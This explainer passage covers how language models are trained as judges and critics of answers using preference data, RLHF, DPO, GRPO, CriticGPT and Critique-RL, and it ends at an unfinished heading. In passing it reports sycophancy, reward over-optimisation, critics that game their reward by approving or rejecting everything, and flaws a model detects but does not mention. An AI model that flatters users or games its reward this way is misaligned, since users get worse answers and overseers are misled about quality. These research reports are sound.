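# Training language models to judge and criticise their own outputs by user preferences

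## What does it mean for a model to judge its own answer by what users want?

A large language model can assess text as well as write it, including text it has just written. Developers use these assessments to pick the best of several draft replies, to compare new models with old ones and, increasingly, to train models. In training, one model writes an answer, the same model or another assesses it, and the assessment determines how the first model changes. Answers are usually judged by what people prefer, because many requests to a chatbot have no answer key.

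Suppose a parent asks a model, "In two sentences I can read to my six-year-old, why does the Moon change shape?" The model drafts two answers. Answer A reads, "The Sun always lights up one half of the Moon. As the Moon goes round the Earth, we see different amounts of the lit half." Answer B reads, "The Moon plays hide-and-seek with us! Each night the Earth's shadow creeps a little further across its face, until the Moon has gone. Then the shadow slides away again, and the big round Moon comes back to say good night." B is livelier, but it has three sentences instead of two, and its explanation is wrong because the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not the monthly phases.

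A developer can ask a model for a critique, which describes what is right or wrong with an answer. A good critique of B would mention the shadow and the extra sentence. The developer can also ask a model to choose between A and B, or ask the model that wrote B whether B did what the parent asked. A model that writes critiques is called a critic, and a model that gives a verdict (a score or a choice) is called a judge. A model's critique or verdict on its own answer is called a self-critique.

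A judge that does one of these tasks well may do the others badly. It can choose A for a bad reason, such as A being shorter. Choosing also requires only a comparison, while deciding whether B met the request requires a fixed standard, which both answers might fail. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that a single judge's scores and choices can contradict each other. It may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then pick the one it scored 4 when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but not X to Z.

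The simplest judge is a model given instructions but no special training. Lambert (2026) reprints a well-known prompt for this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these training methods. The prompt tells the model to compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard their order and length, explain its judgement briefly, and finish with a code for A, B or a tie. Telling the model to disregard order and length may not stop them from affecting its judgement.

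### From people's choices to a score

Most judges learn, directly or indirectly, from preference pairs: two answers to one request, with a label recording which one a human rater preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives the standard account of how to collect them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so this yields labels much faster than showing two answers at a time. The contractors had to infer as best they could what the writer of the prompt wanted, and skip prompts that were too unclear.

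Some developers also ask raters how strong their preference is. Lambert describes an eight-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint and therefore no ties. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner and the loser. The label also leaves out the rater's reason, so if a rater prefers A to B in the Moon example, developers can't tell from the data whether the astronomy or the sentence count decided it.

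Developers can build some pairs without a rater. For a request such as "write a poem about a goldfish and start each sentence with the letter g", a developer can run a model once with the rule about the letter and once without it, then label the first poem as preferred. In mathematics, a developer can label a right answer as preferred over a wrong one. This works for verifiable tasks, those whose answers a program can check. A program could count the sentences in A and B, but it couldn't determine which one suits a six-year-old.

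From the pairs, developers train a scalar reward model, which reads a request and an answer and outputs a single number. They usually start from an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that produces the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

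Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A 69% of the time. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked A, the loss is −ln(0.69), or about 0.37. If the rater picked B, the model gave that choice a probability of only 0.31, so the loss is about 1.17. Training shifts the model's weights so that the chosen answer scores higher relative to the rejected one, with larger shifts when the prediction was worse.

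Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to fix the zero point by hand, shifting all scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. A reward model trained on pairs learns to rank answers to the same request, but it doesn't learn what score counts as good enough. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct. It was only preferred to the other answer, and both may have been wrong. The scores can therefore be used to choose between A and B, but they are a poor basis for saying that either did what the parent asked.

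To test how well such models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which two contractors agreed with each other, about 73%. The small drop between groups suggests that the models had learned something more general than the habits of particular contractors, though all the contractors had passed the same screening test.

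### Three ways to train on preferences

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model to imitate good answers written by people, and then train a reward model on preference pairs. In the last stage, the policy (the model being trained to answer users) writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers, and the roughly 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage carried no human labels. Because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, they also penalised the policy for drifting far from its starting point. This limits over-optimisation, in which scores keep rising while real quality stalls or falls. The results made the method well known, as raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion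 parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

RLHF in this form needs another network, often as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward, so that training can tell an unusually good answer from an ordinary answer to an easy prompt. (Reinforcement-learning papers call this network a "critic", which is unrelated to written criticism.) *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without this network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the group's average score serves as the expected reward. If four answers to the Moon question score 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the average is 0.5. The first answer is 0.7 above average and becomes more likely, while the other three are below average and become less likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same procedure,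 including a last step that divides each difference by the spread of scores in the group. Lambert points out that when nearly all the answers score alike, this division gives the few that differ a disproportionately large effect on training. When all the answers score exactly alike, the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a fixed collection of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For each pair, training raises the probability that the model would write the chosen answer and lowers the probability of the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. The update is larger when the model still ranks the two in the wrong order. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and reports that it matched or beat existing forms of RLHF with almost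 no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits it with more stable training. The original paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to the fact that, after DPO, the amount by which a model has become more likely to write an answer works as a score for that answer. In this limited sense, every model trained with DPO can judge its own answers, though the score comes without reasons. The paper left open how over-optimisation shows up when there is no separate score to monitor.

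Because the pairs only rank answers against each other, all three methods do too. If every answer in a group repeats the shadow story, a group-relative update still makes the highest-scoring one more likely.

### Why a model does the judging

The most obvious reason to use a model as the judge is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and over ten dollars for some prompts, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. Human labels also take longer to collect. A typical contract delivers them in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers have to book raters for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Preference data helps most when it covers answers from the model being trained or a close relative, but that model keeps changing while people label its earlier answers. A judge that runs during training can label the new answers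 as the model produces them.

The reasons for a judgement matter as well. If a reward model gives answer B a score of 0.4, nobody can tell from the score whether the shadow or the third sentence was at fault. A language model can explain the problem in words. Li and colleagues distinguish three outputs from a judge: the verdict, an explanation of it, and feedback on how to improve the answer. Some developers have built explanation into the reward model itself. *RM-R1* (2025), for example, presents a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

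Many requests have answers that no program could check. When Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI, about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. A reader could prefer either poem, and no fact makes one of them the right answer.

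None of this shows that a model judges well. The case that it does rests partly on an intuition, shared by Lambert and much of the field, that it is far easier for people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. That seems plausible for length, tone and following instructions, but less so for facts, at least when the same model writes and judges the answer. A model that has picked up the shadow story from its training data may write answer B and then approve it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from models are consistent but biased. Bias is arguably worse for training, because noise tends to average out over many labels and a bias shared by all of them does not.

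*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which predates ChatGPT, described a family of Google dialogue models in which a single model wrote candidate replies and then rated them. Crowdworkers had labelled whether each reply in thousands of conversations made sense, was specific to the conversation, was interesting and was safe. The developers turned each label into training text made up of the conversation, the reply, the name of a quality, such as "sensible", and a 1 or a 0. The model learned to predict that digit. To rate a new draft, the system added the name of the quality to the end and read off the probability of the desired digit. This took only a few extra tokens, since the model had already processed the draft. The system dropped candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, ranked the rest by giving sensibleness three times the weight of specificity or interestingness,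 and sent the top-ranked reply.

LaMDA's developers also used its ratings to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000, and trained the model further on what remained. The ratings therefore influenced what the model learned by selecting its training data, though they were not yet used as a reward.

The choice of qualities mattered a great deal, because a judge that scored only sensibleness would have rewarded dull answers. Thoppilan and colleagues cite a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scores 70% on sensibleness, more than some large dialogue models did. The list therefore also included specificity and interest.

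### What a rater picks, what this user wants, and what is correct

LaMDA's ratings were predictions of what crowdworkers would mark, which is different from whether the reply is right or whether the user will be happy with it. In the Moon example, A is correct, but a rater who is hazy about astronomy may well pick B for its warmth. The parent may want neither. "Different amounts of the lit half" could lose a six-year-old, and only the parent knows whether they were hoping for something to act out with a torch and an orange.

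Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged a gap between raters and users: their contractors had not written the prompts, so their reading of a prompt could differ from what its author intended. The researchers also tested truthfulness separately rather than treating preference as a measure of it. They had contractors mark, yes or no, whether an answer invented facts and whether it obeyed explicit limits such as "two paragraphs or less". The instructions for choosing the better answer also changed, from putting helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

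The targets often improve together, which helps to explain why people confuse them. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, the InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 did (21% of the time versus 41%). But one target can also improve while another gets worse. Raters preferred the small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, yet the small model did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 of its own size.

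Ratings from users themselves, for instance through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, show directly what users approve of, but they can be a less reliable guide to whether an answer is true. People tend to reward answers that flatter them or agree with what they already think, a pattern researchers call sycophancy. For example, a parent who grew up with the shadow story would fault answer B only for being a sentence too long. For this reason, Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, and he traces the question to John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT authors.

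## How is a model trained to write useful criticism?

A critique can give the reason that a score or preference label leaves out, but it has to be the right reason. In the Moon example, a model that acted on the critique "Too playful for a child" of answer B would write a duller answer with the same mistake. Developers have trained critics in three main ways: by having them imitate human-written critiques, by rewarding critiques that people rate highly, and by rewarding critiques that lead to better answers.

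### Imitating human critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) is the founding work on this, done at OpenAI. The task was topic-based summarisation, in which a model summarises the parts of a text that concern one subject. Human raters wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles. In one example, a story's last words reveal that its king comes from the video game Minecraft. The first answer was that the story is set in a medieval kingdom, the critique was that the answer should mention the video game, and the revised answer does so.

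The researchers collected critiques in rounds. They first trained a model only to summarise. Raters then read its summaries and listed the flaws, one per critique and roughly in order of importance. They graded each flaw from minor to critical and often rewrote the summary to fix the flaw. In a later round, a newer model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and raters marked which were valid and helpful. The final training set included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of whether a critique helped.

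A single model learned to write a summary, predict whether a rater would find a flaw in it, write a critique, predict whether a rater would find the critique helpful, and revise the summary. It learned these tasks by imitation, meaning that training made it more likely to produce what the raters had written or marked. The researchers trained one model on all the tasks so that the critic would be able to find any flaw the summariser could recognise.

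In a test of the critiques, raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight model-written critiques on screen. They listed about 50% more flaws when they had the critiques. The share of the model's summaries they found fault with rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Assisted raters might have listed more flaws only because they accepted bad suggestions. Saunders and colleagues therefore had some raters write misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that was hard to spot. Other raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted raters valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted raters. The additional criticism was therefore about as sound as the rest, although most of it concerned minor flaws, often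 omissions. Critiques written by people were still helpful more often than the model's.

The study also compared five models of different sizes. Larger models wrote better summaries, so their remaining flaws were harder to find. Raters found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% for the worst. Even so, larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than smaller models did of theirs. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, and the researchers saw no strong reason to treat it as a general law.

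Large models could also use their critiques to improve their summaries, while small ones gained little or nothing. But critiques worked better than a bare request to improve the summary only when the model wrote several and kept the one it predicted to be most helpful. Writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well. In this study, critiques helped the people checking the summaries more than they helped the model revise them.

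Expert critiques are expensive, so later researchers looked for cheaper ones for models to imitate. For *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small Meta model on replies to answers on Stack Exchange and Reddit, plus 1,317 critiques that they paid professionals to write. They kept a reply that called an answer wrong only if the reply had more net votes than the answer. Human evaluators rated Shepherd's critiques about as highly as those of ChatGPT at the time.

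A stronger model can now write the training examples. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write rubrics (lists of criteria), scores, reasons and suggested edits. They kept only cases where two models from other companies gave the same score, which left over a million examples. Their critic's revisions improved 73% of answers and left 93% at least as good as before. But GPT-5 also judged those revisions, so the figures partly measure how well the critic learned GPT-5's standards.

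### Flaws that a model detects but does not mention

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether their models mentioned all the flaws they could detect. A model might assign an answer a high probability of being flawed and yet, when asked for a critique, write only that it should be shorter. They compared the models' abilities to generate answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and critique them.

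The researchers compared the model's generation, discrimination and critiquing abilities by using each to choose between two summaries from the same model, then measuring the quality of the chosen summaries. For generation, they picked a summary at random, which gives the model's average quality. For discrimination, they picked the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. For critiquing, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers picked the summary with the less serious flaw.

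Choosing answers by discrimination or critique beat choosing at random, except on tasks that a model couldn't do at all. Researchers call this advantage of recognising good answers over producing them the generation-verification gap. For summaries, discrimination beat critiquing by about the same amount at every model size. The same was true of a logic puzzle, but critiquing did better on addition and reading comprehension. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account of the study, concludes that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

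One other possible explanation is that a discriminator can use clues unrelated to any particular flaw, such as a writing style that the model associates with careless raters. In that case, there would be no hidden critique. On the other hand, the test favoured critiquing by having a person discard invalid critiques, and critiquing still did worse on summaries. The result is best read as evidence that a model's critiques can leave out information that its yes-or-no verdicts contain, but it doesn't show what that information is.

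### Learning from ratings of critiques

Saunders and colleagues noted that a model trained by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have written. People may still recognise a good critique that they couldn't have written, and the training of OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, relied on this ability. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to critique computer code by applying RLHF to contractors' ratings of critiques.

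Rating critiques of code is hard, because a contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is true or whether the critique has missed something worse. The researchers therefore had each contractor insert a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written and describe it as if they had found it in a review. The same contractor then rated critiques of the program, knowing of at least one bug that a good critique should mention. To keep the bugs subtle, the researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were better.

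CriticGPT could also find mistakes that nobody had planted. In one case, ChatGPT had written a function meant to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would pass the check.

On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons. The paper's abstract describes these as comparisons with human critiques, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes them as comparisons with ChatGPT's.

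The main difficulty was a trade-off between catching bugs and inventing them. A critique that lists ten suspected problems is more likely to include the real one than a critique that lists two, but also more likely to include false or trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT cautious. Its complaints were more often correct, but it sometimes missed more bugs than ChatGPT did.

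For each answer, a search generated 28 candidate critiques from CriticGPT and chose the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it flagged. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also invented more. Developers could therefore adjust this balance without retraining the critic, but nobody knew which balance would produce the best training data. Testing each setting would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

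Pairing the critic with a person also helped. Contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft they could edit. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. According to OpenAI, other contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

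McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had marked "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only those in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. They show that CriticGPT can direct reviewers to answers worth checking again, but not that reading a critique makes a reviewer four times as likely to spot a given flaw.

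The study didn't train a new policy on the improved labels, so it didn't show whether better critiques lead to better answers. The researchers warned that a critic could remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which might make training worse. The tests also used short programs whose bugs a critic could usually point to in one place.

### Rewarding what a critique achieves

A rating measures how useful a critique looks to the person reading it. Another way to measure usefulness is to give the critique to the model that wrote the answer, usually called the actor, and check whether its revised answer is better. On verifiable tasks, a program can check both answers, so this kind of training needs no human ratings.

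*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the obvious reward for a critic, one point for every revision that turns out right, can fail. Suppose an actor does 100 sums and gets 70 right. One critic approves every answer, so nothing changes. Another calls every answer wrong, so the actor redoes all the sums, correcting 12 of the 30 wrong answers but spoiling 20 of the 70 right ones. The table compares these critics with one that always judges correctly, and so prompts the same 12 corrections without spoiling any right answers. It also includes another reward that Xi and colleagues tried, which gives 1 point for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right.

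| Critic | Right answers after revision (1 point each) | Points when corrections earn more | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70 | 14 | 70 |
| Rejects everything | 62 | 22 | 30 |
| Always judges correctly | 82 | 26 | 100 |

The simple reward gives a critic more for approving every answer than for rejecting every answer, and the alternative does the opposite. An accurate critic would earn the most under either scheme, but training may settle on approving or rejecting everything before it produces one. The critic can also earn the full reward for a false verdict if it calls a correct answer wrong and the actor redoes the calculation and gets the same result.

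Xi and colleagues observed both habits when they trained a small model to critique solutions to school maths problems. Rewarding the critic when the revised answer was right produced a critic that discouraged changes, which protected right answers but corrected few wrong ones. Rewarding the change in correctness from the first answer to the revision had the same effect. The scheme that gave a larger reward for corrections produced a critic that fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. Each critic became better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the others.

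Their solution was to train two abilities in turn. The first is discriminability, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In this stage, the critic judges each step of a solution and then the final answer, and earns a point if its final verdict matches the checker's. The second ability is helpfulness, which means giving feedback that leads to a right revision. The reward in this stage is:

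reward = (1 if the revision is right) + β × (1 if the verdict is right) − a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic

Here β sets how much the verdict still counts toward the reward. The critic now gets less reward for a false alarm that the actor ignores than for a correct approval, even though the final answer is right in both cases. The actor stays fixed throughout training, so any improvement comes from the critic.

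On MATH, a set of competition problems, an actor with 7 billion parameters got 45.7% right without a critic. It got 51.8% with a critic trained by imitation and 58.4% with one trained by Critique-RL. The method of *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards only the outcome of the revision, reached 53.9% in Xi and colleagues' tests. The gap between these last two critics was larger when they judged first answers, where the Critique-RL critic was correct 85.2% of the time and the outcome-only critic 71.4%.

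A critic gives the actor a second attempt, so part of the gain could come from extra computation. Xi and colleagues checked this by training an actor directly with reinforcement learning and taking the most common of 12 answers. This method scored 56.8%, below the result of a single critique and revision. The critic helped much less when the actor was already strong, adding only two points for a reasoning model that solved 84.6% of a subset of MATH without a critic.

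With a smaller actor and critic, the full method reached 48.6% accuracy on MATH. Accuracy fell to 47.6% without the first stage, and to 47.3% without the second stage's verdict reward and drift penalty. Those two terms improved discriminability more than they improved the revised answers. The critic's verdicts were correct 82.8% of the time with them and 77.7% without.

Outcome-only training can also teach some judgement. The critic in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* was trained only on programming tasks but scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers in several subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, had a comparable score. More recent work has kept the two-part reward. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in pairs of images and text, rewards scores that match the correctness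 of a draft and feedback that improves the revision. Feedback that produces no visible improvement gets no reward, which discourages generic advice.

### Critics for answers that no program can check

Most user requests have no checker to supply these rewards. Saunders and colleagues also pointed out that people want different things, so on a subjective task some rater may criticise any answer. They thought critiques might still help, because a critic could list an answer's flaws and let each person pick out the ones that mattered to them.

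A reward model can replace the checker. Xi and colleagues tried this on news summaries. They rewarded the critic when its score for a summary was close to the reward model's, and when its criticism led to a revision that the reward model scored higher. On a ten-point scale, the critic's average error fell from 2.8 points to 1.0, and the revised summaries scored slightly higher than those revised with an untrained critic. Xi and colleagues used the same reward model for training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show that readers would prefer the summaries.

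Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied critiques of creative writing and research reports in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They argue that how useful a critique is depends on the actor, the model that has to carry it out. When they replaced a critic with a larger one and kept the same actor, a judge rated the critiques more highly, but the actor often followed them no better. A larger actor given the same critiques followed them much more closely and improved its answers more.

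A martial-arts story illustrates the problem. The smaller critic suggested a few local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the actor made most of them. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. A judge scored the larger critic's critique higher, at 9.0 out of 10 against 8.3. But the actor adopted only scattered pieces of it, and the judge's score for how well the revision followed the critique was 3.5, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic. The researchers chose this case because it showed this pattern, so it isn't evidence that smaller critics are usually better.

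They therefore designed a reward that assesses the whole exchange. A judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, receives the request, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It gives four preliminary scores:

- validity: whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness and offers something to act on
- adherence: whether the actor did what the critique asked
- targeted gain: whether the revision improved the aspect that the critique addressed
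- faithfulness: whether the critique and revision stayed true to the original request

The judge then gives a single score from 1 to 10, which is the only reward. In the Moon example, suppose the critique complains about the tone and the actor happens to correct the astronomy while rewriting. A reward based on the final answer alone would credit the critique for that correction, but the judge's score should not.

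For each first answer, the critic writes four critiques, and the actor revises the answer once using each critique. GRPO then makes the higher-scoring critiques more likely. The researchers next train the actor with DPO, using revisions that a judge preferred to the first answer. In the co-evolving version, they alternate between training the critic and training the actor for three rounds, so that the critic adapts to the actor's current weaknesses.

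To test the combined score, they also trained critics on two simpler rewards, one that rated only the quality of the critique and one that only compared the revision with the first answer. WritingBench is a set of writing tasks scored by a model. The last column gives the share of expected key points that the actor's research reports covered.

| Source of critiques | WritingBench, after one revision | WritingBench, after training the actor | Key points covered, after training the actor |
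|---|---|---|---|
| None (original actor) | 72.3 | 72.3 | 71.9% |
| Larger critic, no special training | 73.8 | 75.4 | 73.5% |
| Critic rewarded for critique quality | 74.2 | 75.2 | 74.2% |
| Critic rewarded for outcome gain | 74.4 | 75.6 | 74.4% |
| Critic rewarded with the combined score | 75.1 | 76.0 | 75.2% |
| Combined score, co-evolving | not reported | 76.7 | 76.1% |

The combined score beat both simpler rewards, but only by small margins. After the actor's training, it beat outcome gain by just 0.3 points on WritingBench, while every kind of critic raised the original actor's score by about three points or more. The researchers repeated the test by generating new answers from each trained actor, so the repeats don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

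The content of the critiques mattered. Revising with the matching critique raised the WritingBench score by 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for revising without any critique and about 0.6 for revising with a critique meant for a different answer. Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another company, agreed with the reward judge on the best of four critique-and-revision attempts for nearly 90% of requests, counting ties.

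Three students compared answers to 50 of the writing prompts without knowing which system had produced them. By majority vote, they preferred the actor trained with the combined-score critic to the one trained with the larger untrained critic on 35 prompts, with 7 losses and 7 ties. They preferred the co-evolving version to the version trained in one stage by 36 to 5, with 8 ties. They didn't compare the combined score with the two simpler rewards, so the evidence that it works better than those rewards comes entirely from model judges.

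Kim and colleagues also tested whether a critic trained for one actor would help another. A critic trained for a Qwen actor with 8 billion parameters raised that actor's WritingBench score by 3.6 points. Critics trained for a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Llama model raised the same actor's score by 2.8 and 2.3 points, respectively. Critics can therefore transfer between models, but a developer who keeps improving the actor has reason to keep retraining its critic.

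## How is a model trained to say which answer people would prefer?

A sound critique of each answer can still fail to show which is better, since both usually have faults. To train a policy, developers need a verdict they can turn into reward. Prompting an existing model is the easiest way to get one, but its verdicts often differ from the labels in preference data. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Generative Reward Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and UltraFeedback, a collection of 61,000 preference pairs labelled by another model. When asked for a verdict alone, Llama matched the label 52% of the time, little better than chance. Having it reason first and taking the most common of 32 verdicts raised this to 68%. Scalar reward models trained on the pairs reached 73 to 74%.

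### Rewarding the verdict

A generative reward model starts out as a prompted judge, and developers then train it on preference pairs. Given a request x and answers A and B, the judge π samples a critique c and then a verdict v:

c ~ π(c | x, A, B), then v ~ π(v | x, A, B, c)

The reward compares the verdict with the human label:

reward = 1 if v matches the label, 0 if it does not

Training raises the average reward, which is the share of sampled verdicts that match the labels. The critique affects the reward only by changing which verdict is likely to follow.

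Suppose the human rater in the Moon example preferred A, the correct two-sentence answer. In one training step, the judge reads the request and both answers, then writes four critiques, each with a verdict. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.5, from each critique's reward.

| Critique | Verdict | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B blames the Earth's shadow, which causes eclipses, not phases." | A | 1 | +0.5 |
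| "B is warmer and more fun for a child." | B | 0 | −0.5 |
| "A is shorter, so it must be clearer." | A | 1 | +0.5 |
| "B describes more of what the child will see." | B | 0 | −0.5 |

The update makes every word of the first and third critiques more likely and every word of the other two less likely. The judge becomes more inclined to check the astronomy, and equally more inclined to favour short answers. Later pairs in which the rater chose the longer answer will counteract the preference for short answers. Training therefore removes some bad reasons over time, but not a shortcut that predicts the labels well. If the rater had picked B for its warmth, the same update would have trained the judge to overlook the shadow.

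### From imitation to reinforcement learning

*Critique-out-Loud* (2024) combined written critiques with scalar reward modelling. Its judge writes a critique of an answer and then produces a numerical score through an added layer, so the score can depend on the critique.

Mahan and colleagues had the judge give its verdict in words instead, and compared several ways of training it. In one, they sampled critiques, kept those that ended in the right verdict and trained the judge to imitate them. Its accuracy was 67%, no better than with prompting. In another, they used DPO, with critiques that led to the right verdict as the chosen texts and those that led to the wrong one as the rejected texts. Accuracy reached 74%, so the judge learned much of what it needed from the failed critiques.

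A judge trained to give only the label, with no critique, did about equally well on UltraFeedback. The evidence for generative judges came from unfamiliar data, where Mahan and colleagues report that they beat scalar reward models by 10 to 45%. One of their examples resembles the Moon question. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, and one answer names two while the other names three. The untrained judge counted the third animal in that answer's favour. The DPO-trained judge chose the answer with two animals because the user had asked for two.

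Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used no human preference labels. They took about 20,000 requests that people had made to chatbots, mostly ones that called for reasoning. A model answered each request, then wrote a similar but different request and a good answer to it. This second answer served as the rejected answer to the original request. For the Moon question, the altered request might be "Why does the Moon sometimes go dark for an hour or two?" A good answer to that would describe the Earth's shadow, which would be fluent and true but wouldn't answer the parent's question.

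The starting judge was Llama 3 70B. For each pair, the researchers sampled 15 critiques with verdicts, kept one whose verdict matched the built-in label, and dropped the pair if none did. They trained the model to imitate the kept critiques, used the improved judge to write the next batch, and repeated this for five rounds. On RewardBench, a test set of chosen and rejected answers, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. Training the same model in a similar way on about 10,000 human-labelled examples gave 85.6%.

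The improvement was much smaller on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences between chat answers. Agreement rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. The made-up pairs probably taught the judge to spot an answer that misses the request, which helps less when both answers are reasonable and people differ over which they prefer. There was also little room to improve, since experts agree with each other only about 80% of the time on such pairs.

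In 2025, reinforcement learning on verdicts became the usual method. DeepSeek researchers presented DeepSeek-GRM in April of that year. It writes its own principles for each request before it scores the answers, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models. The principles might be accuracy and simple words for the Moon question, or correctness and speed for a program. The training method, self-principled critique tuning, uses reinforcement learning to improve the principles and the critiques together. *ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as pointwise, meaning that it gives each answer its own score. It can therefore rate one answer or many, whereas a judge trained only to choose needs a pair.

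J1 and RM-R1, both from 2025, also reward the judge for correct verdicts. J1 uses reinforcement learning to train the reasoning that comes before the verdict. RM-R1 adds an earlier stage that trains the judge to imitate high-quality reasoning, including a rubric for the request.

Small models trained this way can score almost as well on RewardBench as GPT-4o, a far larger model that was only prompted to judge. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 85.7% for a J1 judge with 8 billion parameters, 85.2% for an RM-R1 judge with 7 billion, and 86.7% for GPT-4o. In the comparison by Qin and colleagues, an RM-R1 judge with 32 billion parameters scores 90.9%, and DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion, scores 90.4%. These judges started from different models and were trained on different data, so the scores don't show which training method is best.

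### Why several verdicts beat one

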